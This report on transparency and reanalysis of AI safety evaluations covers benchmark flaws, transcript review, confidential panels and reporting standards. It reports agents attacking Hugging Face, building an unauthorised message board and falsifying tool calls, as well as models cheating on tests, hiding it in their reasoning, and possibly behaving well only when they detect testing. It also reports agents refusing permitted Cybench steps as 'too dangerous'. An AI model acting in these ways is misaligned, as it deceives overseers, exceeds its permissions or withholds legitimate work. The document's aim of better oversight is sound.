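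Public transcripts have already helped outsiders do such checks. Users of SWE-bench discovered that agents could find the later fix in a project's history. The benchmark's repository includes transcripts of leaderboard submissions, so the public could assess how much this loophole had affected earlier results, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI also learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting.

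If testers have good reasons not to publish their transcripts, CAISI suggests sharing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks, or at least the test settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. A subset would probably reveal a wrong internet setting, but could easily miss five bad passes in 498 tasks.

Reviewers can also find harm that the original score was not designed to measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how researchers there used an AI auditor to check transcripts from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, against a list of rules for handling accounts and payments. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

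### Errors in the tasks and tests

Transcripts reveal a flaw in a task only if an agent encounters it. For example, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that transcript analysis can show that an agent was able to reach the correct answers if it actually did so. To find flaws that no agent has encountered, or to understand why correct solutions failed the tests, an outsider needs the tasks and the test code.

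SWE-bench Verified shows how much scoring rules can matter. Each task comes from a fault that programmers have already fixed, and an agent's solution passes only if it passes all the project's tests for that fix. Before releasing the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI audited again, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one.

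In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for instance, imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one task, the tests covered three faults in a mathematical function when the description covered only one.

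The 138 tasks were those that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. A model that failed only those tasks would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The apparent limit on progress may therefore have been largely due to flawed tests. OpenAI's method of selecting tasks was good for finding tests that reject correct solutions, but poor for finding tests that accept wrong ones, such as those CAISI found o4-mini passing.

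A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when the test is meant to warn of harmful abilities. OpenAI tracks autonomous coding as part of its policy on such abilities. Its February 2026 audit recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to a NeuronFeed news summary, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI has since found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks also.

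FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar trouble. Epoch AI had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the list of changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

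Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that correcting the errors raised the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar. Such errors may therefore undermine a claim that a model scored below some limit, even if comparisons between models still hold.

Anyone could examine the SWE-bench tests because the tasks are public. Epoch has published only 12 of its FrontierMath problems, so outsiders had little chance of discovering errors in the other 326. Epoch deserves credit for finding and announcing the errors itself, but for most of the problems readers had to rely on an estimated error rate of 1 in 20.

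### Outside review of the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine records of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains what they received and what they could learn from it.

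The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board the agents had created without permission. The reviewers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved.

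The reviewers at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection would tend to miss agents that used the message board but didn't join the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had interacted with the board. To check how complete this set was, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Outsiders need two separate records of the same events to do this kind of check.

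The reviewers concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal its answers.

The reviewers found that agents had falsified their own tool calls in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden changes. Developers who want outsiders to trust their transcripts should therefore keep copies that the agents under test cannot alter.

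There was also far too much for the reviewers to read, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had lied to them.

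OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts and interviews, as well as running every model involved and searching its training data.

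OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and allowed no more than thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. In a forum discussion of the report, a reader called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport-accident investigators have. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions. They also say they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

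The review is much better evidence than OpenAI's own account alone, because the reviewers could choose their own analyses and ask for missing data. But readers of the report can't reanalyse the incident from thirty quotations, so they have to trust the reviewers.

### What a protocol must fix

Even perfect scores are hard to interpret if the test conditions are unknown. The table lists the conditions that a protocol should fix before a test and the report should disclose afterwards.

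| Condition | What the protocol should specify | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the exact version and the company serving it | the released model may differ from the tested one |
| Safeguards | which filters and refusals are on or off | a test with filters on may hide abilities that remain without them |
| Prompts | all instructions, including the system prompt | wording affects refusals and cheating |
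| Tools | software, internet access and permitted sites | an agent may find the answers online or lack a program it needs |
| Budgets | tokens, time and what happens at the limit | a model may fail only because it ran out |
| Attempts | runs per task and how they combine into a score | one success in ten tries is easier than success on the first |
| Elicitation | the methods tried, the effort spent and the tasks used for practice | weak prompting can make a strong model look weak |
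| Scorer | the model or people used, the judge prompt, thresholds and error rates | another scorer may give the same transcript a different score |
| Exclusions | rules for crashes, refusals and cheating | dropping a few runs can change the conclusion |

A "judge prompt" is the set of instructions given to an AI scorer. Without it, a reader doesn't know, for example, whether a model's failed attempt to delete a file counts as a harmful action.

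For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes the full prompt, the code, and the software libraries with their version numbers. A model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on a problem. If it reaches 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message, and it scores zero if it reaches the limit without submitting one. Readers who know these rules can ask how many zeros came from wrong answers and how many from running out of tokens. Epoch also lets readers view complete logs for the public problems.

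The correct settings may depend on what a test is meant to show. AISI runs cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off because it wants to know what a capable attacker could do. It notes that the public doesn't get the models in this form. A developer who wants to show that its filters work should test with them on. Both results can be right, but someone who confuses them will either exaggerate the risk from ordinary users or underestimate what an attacker who got past the filters could do.

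The conditions can also affect one another, as when a change to the agent's prompt changes the scorer's error rate. In CAISI's CVE-Bench tests, the prompt had forbidden agents to look up further information about a security flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the affected program's source code. CAISI rewrote the prompt to allow such downloads, and its transcript reviewers then raised fewer false alarms.

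### When a model seems unable to do something

Elicitation matters most when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Completing a task without cheating shows that the model can do it, but a failure may come from a lack of ability, a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small budget or a refusal to try.

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe running the 40 Cybench puzzles ten times each, with a generous limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that agents had declined to carry out key steps, often because these were "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

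If a developer had reported the scores alone, readers might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. But the models may have had the skill and not used it, and someone else might find a prompt that gets them to use it. The developer could truthfully report that the models rarely solved the puzzles under these conditions, which is a much weaker claim than saying they were unable to solve them.

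The number of attempts makes a similar difference. A model that solves a task in 5% of independent attempts will fail ten in a row 60% of the time, and testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can try hundreds of times will probably succeed. The token budget also matters. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the testers haven't found the limit of the model's ability, so a report should give results at several budgets.

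A reader should ask more about elicitation when the result is reassuring. The protocol should state which prompts and tools the testers tried, how much time and computing power they used, and whether they tested a version of the model trained not to refuse. Readers can check the transcripts to see whether the failures look like real attempts.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is a particular problem for claims about harmful behaviour, because the model may behave well only when it detects a test.

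Suppose the model recognised the test in 25 of the 50 runs and avoided harmful actions in all 25. Both harmful runs would have come from the other 25, so the best estimate of the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test would be 8%, with an exact 95% interval from 1% to 26%. The developer's 4% would average the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, and the former might never occur in real use.

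Small clues can reveal that a model is being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only after AgentHarm's release. An outsider could find this in a transcript that includes tool outputs, but not in one that records only the prompt and the model's answers.

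Finding no sign of awareness is weaker evidence, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. METR observed a lot of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that if a later model shows much less bad behaviour, this could be because it has learned to evade detection. METR also says that outsiders can't rule this out in a normal pre-release test without deep access to the developer's systems.

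### When reasoning text is withheld or summarised

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show why a model did something, which the action alone often doesn't. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the parameter had been added in a certain version of the software, which suggested that the release notes were in its training data. Someone who saw only the solution might have attributed it to the model's skill.

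Developers sometimes withhold a model's reasoning or provide only a summary. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. Some reasoning is also never written down. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classified as cheating.

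A summary adds another source of error, because whoever writes it decides what matters. Wijk and colleagues found that their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the reviewers could correct it because they had the original text.

*Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing long transcripts, reduces this risk by linking each item in its report to the part of the transcript it came from. These links help only readers who can open the transcript. If a developer releases only summaries, it should at least disclose how it produced them and let an outside reviewer compare a random sample with the originals.

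Even the full text isn't a complete record of why a model acted. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The text may become even less reliable if a developer penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, since the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided this kind of training. Readers can't tell from the transcripts whether a developer has trained a model this way, so the developer should disclose that too.

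## Materials that are dangerous to publish or would spoil the test

Some of the prompts, transcripts and protocols that outsiders need could help someone make a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. Publishing others would ruin the test for later models. These are good reasons to withhold those materials, but a developer that withholds a whole evaluation because part of it is dangerous may also be withholding much that is harmless.

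### Reasons for withholding

The most serious reason to withhold material is that it is hazardous. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain detailed questions about pathogens and their correct answers, and in its guidance ISED advises evaluators against publishing such data sets. The same reason applies to transcripts in which the model answers correctly and to scoring rules that reveal which steps matter. It doesn't apply to the number of runs, the stopping rule, the list of tests or the scorer's error rates, because knowing these doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

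Attack methods, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to publish. But testers can usually disclose how many attacks they tried, how long they spent and how often they succeeded. The reason for withholding these methods is also temporary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

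Test questions can lose their value if they leak into training data, because a model may then score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for about half of 31 models. The risk of leaks justifies withholding the questions, the answers and any transcripts that contain them, but not the scores. It is also a reason to hide the questions from whoever trains the models. A developer that wrote its own test already has the questions, so it can't use this risk as a reason to withhold them from a reviewer who will keep them secret.

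When people take part in a test, or transcripts include real users' conversations, privacy is a reason to withhold names and combinations of details that could identify someone, such as an unusual speciality and an employer. It is rarely a reason to withhold a list of marks without names. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing participants' expertise and training, because readers need both to interpret the results.

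Commercial secrecy, which covers a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data and the code that runs it, is the hardest reason for withholding material to keep within limits. According to a person quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, the software around an agent may be a trade secret and also the reason for the agent's high score. A confidential reviewer could inspect that software. Publishing a count of harmful runs may embarrass a developer but would give competitors little they could use.

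### Three schemes for deciding who sees what

The Frontier Model Forum sorts materials from biology evaluations into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations and an example question with hazardous details removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, may see full threat models and detailed methods. Private question sets, training data and information about particular models' weaknesses generally stay with the developer, the evaluator and any government agency that needs them.

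Under the brief, evaluators should share an item more widely only if they are highly confident that it won't create a hazard, so when in doubt they withhold it. The brief also has no entry for the stopping rule or for a table of outcomes with the task content removed. An evaluator could follow it and publish little more than an overall score and a description of the method.

The right level of disclosure for several items may depend on the result. For instance, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but not if it is unreleased and they found a serious weakness in it. Withholding the name is sensible for a single dangerous finding, but evaluators who publish reassuring results in detail and alarming ones only in outline will mislead readers. A public log of every evaluation, with dates and numbers of runs, would reduce this problem without revealing the weakness.

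Under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by ISED, evaluators should by default be as open as possible, with exceptions for hazardous data, attack methods and test questions that might leak. The guidance distinguishes between what to share with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the model's developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who withhold a data set should explain how they built and validated it, and provide metadata and possibly synthetic examples. They should also disclose their relationship with the developer.

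Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors who withhold dangerous materials should have to qualify their safety claims. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough, with the version tested, the conditions and the uncertainty. If the materials are safe to release, the authors publish them and the claim has the full support of an ordinary empirical result. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel examines the materials, the public gets a summary and the panel's assessment, and the authors may make a "strong but qualified" claim.

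If even a panel can't see the materials, the authors may mention the result only as background, not as evidence that the model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this restriction "right-scaling the claim", and neither of the other schemes has an equivalent.

| | Frontier Model Forum | ISED | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | share only when confident that it is safe | share unless there is a reason not to | publish unless release would be dangerous |
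| Hazardous questions | private, or shared with trusted networks | withheld from the public, with a description of the data set | shown to a confidential panel |
| Score on a private test | public summary | public, with a confidence interval | public summary, with the panel's assessment |
| Who decides | the evaluator | the evaluator | the authors, subject to review |
| Effect of secrecy on the claim | no rule | no rule | the claim must be weaker |

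### Applying the rule to "no dangerous uplift found"

Suppose a developer reports finding no dangerous uplift, meaning its model didn't give people significant extra help towards making a weapon. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, the strongest statement the proposal allows is roughly "we ran an internal test and found no dangerous uplift, but nobody else has checked it". The developer couldn't add that the model is therefore safe to release.

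Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a confidential panel sees the evidence. The claim under review is that a model stayed below the threshold for medium uplift on 2,400 prompts. The panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules, the score for each prompt and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported, but only for a test without agent software. It also notes that nobody checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and that the AI scorer disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

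This panel seems too lenient. An 8% disagreement rate on 2,400 prompts would be 192 answers. If the disagreements were mostly harmful answers that the scorer had marked as harmless, the true rate could be up to 8 percentage points higher than the reported one, which might cross the threshold. The panel could let readers judge this without revealing any prompts by publishing the number of harmful answers, the threshold, and how many of the 16 disagreements in the sample went in each direction.

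Researchers should also claim no more than their test could detect, even if reviewers saw everything. OpenAI's biology study had 25 people in each group. Suppose that 4% of people would reach a worrying score without a model and 16% would reach it with one. A one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level would detect this fourfold increase only about 22% of the time, so a study of this size would usually find no significant uplift. Readers can work this out from the group sizes, which are not hazardous to publish.

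Some experts cited by the Frontier Model Forum generally want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model's failed answers are less useful to an attacker than correct ones, and outsiders have a strong interest in checking a claim that supports release. These are good reasons to publish failed attempts, but not always to publish the questions, which are just as dangerous if the model can't answer them.

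### Substitutes for publication

The easiest substitute to produce is a table of scores with the task content removed. For the 50 invented runs, the developer could label the ten tasks A to J and list the five outcomes for each. Outsiders could then see whether both harmful actions came from one task, fit another statistical model and calculate new intervals. METR does this in its public table for the tasks it keeps private. The labels should show which tasks belong to the same family, or related results will look independent. Outsiders still couldn't check the scorer or the quality of the tasks.

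Readers can check some of the scoring from redacted transcripts. They can confirm that a model deleted a file even if the developer has blacked out the file's contents, but they can't confirm that a blacked-out biology answer was wrong. The developer should give a reason for each redaction, so that readers can tell whether it removed a pathogen's name or a trade secret.

If the developer can share only some transcripts, the reviewers should choose them at random. Suppose the scorer had missed three harmful runs among the 48 it marked as harmless. The true count would be 5 in 50, which is the developer's 10% limit. Reviewers would need to read 30 of the 48 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. If the developer picked the 30 transcripts, reviewers would not have that assurance.

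Synthetic example items show readers what kind of question the test contains and let them try out the scoring rules. But readers can't use them to reanalyse the original results, and a developer could make them easier or clearer than the real items. Reporting the model's score on both sets would at least reveal a large difference in difficulty.

A third party can also keep a secret set of test questions. If a model answers 90 of 100 public questions correctly but only 70 of 100 secret ones drawn from the same pool, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the public questions have probably leaked. NIST began a programme with secret test sets in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers submit models voluntarily, and the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video rather than harmful behaviour.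 Such tests are closer to replication than to reanalysis, which would require the third party to share the outcome for each question.

### Running code on hidden data

Outsiders can also write analysis code that the data holder runs on the hidden data, returning only the results. They could allow for correlated runs, change the weights, or even run a new AI scorer over transcripts they can't see. However, they couldn't read a puzzling transcript to find out what happened. The holder must make sure that the code doesn't simply print the data, and the outsiders have to trust that the holder used the real data.

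A secure enclave reduces the need for trust. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware, so even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running, which each party can check before sending it any secret data.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The paper reports that the evaluation took under two hours, but the model, GPT-2, and the biology questions were already public, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. Many proposals for private audits similarly protect the developer's model but not the evaluator's test, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*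 (2025).

Trask and colleagues tried to protect both the model and the test prompts. Google supplied its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, an evaluation institute, used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed. In the researchers' method, each side checks the enclave's software, uploads its encrypted materials and approves the other's code before anything runs. Either side may hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers.

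The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the software to confirm its hash, and a Google service signed and verified the report on what was running. Enclaves protect users on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. Keeping the prompts secret from Google therefore depended partly on trusting Google.

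An enclave can also certify that a particular model got a particular score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that publishes a signed record in a log, linking hashes of the model, test code and data set to one overall result. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics chip $0.12, though Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on newer chips to be much cheaper.

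Zero-knowledge proofs let anyone verify the result of a calculation without seeing its secret inputs or trusting a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used them to prove that models with secret weights achieved stated scores on public data. But the proofs still take too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

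A certificate for "2 harmful runs in 50" would show that the developer hadn't changed the count or switched the model. It wouldn't show that the scorer was right, or that the developer hadn't first tried nine other set-ups without certificates. If the developer certified the whole table of coded tasks instead of only the total, outsiders could fit other statistical models to data they knew were genuine.

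### Reviewers inside the company

Reviewers inside a company can see the most, but how much they see depends on the terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of disclosure about a developer's own evaluations:

- Minimal disclosure consists of brief assertions. METR, for example, once received OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.
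- Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals.
- Comprehensive disclosure adds full internal reports and red-teaming transcripts.

With minimal disclosure, a reviewer of the 50 runs might learn only that the developer's other tests agreed with the result, and could not reanalyse anything. Substantial disclosure would let the reviewer recalculate the interval and question the method. Only comprehensive disclosure would let the reviewer look for harmful actions that the scorer missed.

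Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model separately. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each word, and lets reviewers train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers the model's full internal workings. They also consider how long access lasts, noting that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

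They combine these into three overall access levels and think developers could already provide the middle one, which gives reviewers grey-box access and detailed descriptions of internal evaluations. Only the highest level includes full internal reports and transcripts. Reviewers at the middle level could therefore run good new tests of the model but couldn't check how the developer had scored its own tests.

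OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data and may talk to researchers, depending on the evaluation. This could allow much deeper reanalysis than any published table. The public will get the assessors' reports, but not necessarily the data behind them.

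### Objections to confidential review

Critics object that the developer chooses its own reviewers and decides what they may publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is part of Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture and was already its business partner.

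The companies reply that they need to protect trade secrets but don't need to control conclusions. OpenAI told Reuters it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled what they published, though it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a contract can limit the damage from redactions. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own independent evidence, to publish what it learns from employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These disclosures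 let readers tell which conclusions to trust less.

These terms don't settle who picks the reviewers. Under the NeurIPS proposal, conference officials would assign each paper to a host institution with the relevant expertise, and reviewers with recent financial ties to the authors' organisation would have to step aside. That is better, although few people are qualified and many of them have worked with the developers.

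Another objection is that nobody can check the confidential reviewers. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already work confidentially. They would also require a public statement of 200 to 500 words on each paper, which is too short for outsiders to reproduce an analysis from. They budget 40 to 60 hours per paper for the whole panel, but spending one minute on each of the 2,400 prompts in their own example would take 40 hours.

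The 29 teams that studied red cards in football reached different conclusions from the same data, so a single panel's verdict may depend on its choice of method. Two panels analysing the data separately would reveal some of this disagreement. The panels could also publish their code and the coded table of scores, so that others could check the statistics even if only the panels could check the transcripts.

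Tiers may also encourage developers to classify too much as dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require a written justification, let the panel move materials to a more open tier, and reject papers that requested confidential review in bad faith. They would also weaken any claim whose evidence stayed entirely secret. This gives developers a reason to show their evidence to a panel, but less reason to publish it, because a "strong but qualified" claim may be all they need. A better safeguard would be to classify each item separately, so that withholding a hazardous set of prompts didn't also keep the number of runs, the stopping rule and the coded scores secret.

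Developers could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. But many safety claims appear in system cards, which NeurIPS doesn't review, so the rules would apply there only if regulators, customers or the developers themselves adopted them.

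## What standards, laws and system cards disclose now

Conference rules don't cover system cards, but several reporting standards and a few laws do. A report that follows these can show readers how a test worked and help them judge what the score means. Reanalysis requires more information, because the reader has to calculate something the developer didn't. In the invented example of 50 runs, an informed reader would know that an AI model did the scoring and that the 95% interval reaches 13.7%, but someone reanalysing the result would also want to know which tasks the two harmful runs came from.

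### STREAM's checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed standard for safety reports. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI scorers.

| Group | What a report should give | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | the threat the test relates to, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example question with a response | judge whether the test is relevant |
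| Scoring | the number and type of questions, the origin of the scoring criteria, the scorer, and its agreement with other scorers | turn a percentage into a count and allow for scoring errors |
| Elicitation | the exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the elicitation methods | ask whether a stronger attempt would have raised the score |
| Performance | an average or maximum, its uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | recalculate an interval |
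| Baseline | human scores and how the testers recruited those people, or another comparison | compare the model with an expert |
| Interpretation | the conclusion, the results that would overturn it, predictions, the time allowed for interpretation, and notable disagreements | see whether the developer could have concluded anything else |

Suppose the 50 runs came from a test of this kind, and the developer met every criterion. Readers would know the number of tasks, the number of runs and the average rate, and could write down the likelihood function. They would also know whether anyone had compared the scorer with human judges. If the developer had said beforehand which results would overturn its conclusion, readers could check whether 2 in 50 was one of them.

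Readers might even be able to work out how harmful runs were spread across tasks when the developer hasn't reported it. With ten tasks, five runs each and two harmful runs in total, the standard error calculated across tasks is 4.0 percentage points if both harmful runs fall on the same task and 2.7 if they fall on different tasks. A reader who knows how the developer calculated the standard error can therefore tell which case occurred. This method stops working as the number of harmful runs grows, because different arrangements can then give the same standard error.

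STREAM's checklist has no entry for the stopping rule, a list of unreported tests, a table of outcomes, the analysis code or the full transcripts. A developer could meet all the criteria without reporting nine other prompt set-ups it had tried, although the entries on elicitation and alternative conditions would make these harder to leave out. STREAM aims to improve reporting, not the tests themselves, and acknowledges in a footnote that even a highly detailed report may not allow replication, because the model version, the software around it or the questions may be private.

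Developers may also leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party and publish a statement from it. This is a reasonable way to handle dangerous topics, but it means a report can meet a criterion without giving the public the details needed to reanalyse the result.

### The o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these companies were already among the most open about such tests. Some competitors had published no report for their leading model, or one with too little detail to compare.

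For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the grades to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the grading involved judgement. The companies had written their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades measure how far practice was from the standard rather than compliance with it.

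| | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | at most 11 of 23 on any test | at most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Labelled confidence interval on the virology test | no | no | yes |
| Human scores on the virology test | yes | yes | no |
| Example question | no | no | no |
| Full elicitation details | no | no | no |
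| Results that would overturn the conclusion | no | no | no |

The virology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, in which models have to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. All three companies used a version of it, but no two reports gave exactly the same information. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any report and found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly met, including eight fully met. A company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying its competitors. No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which include the last three in the table.

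The omissions can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the chart showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison also needs care, because the people answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

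OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so o3 appeared to be no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

SecureBio had to collect new data rather than reanalyse existing results, because even a complete table of o3's single-choice answers would not have shown how it would do on the harder version. But readers would have had a reason to doubt the tie if they had known that OpenAI had departed from the usual format and that the easier format might have reached its ceiling. OpenAI could hardly have pointed out the difference at the time, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

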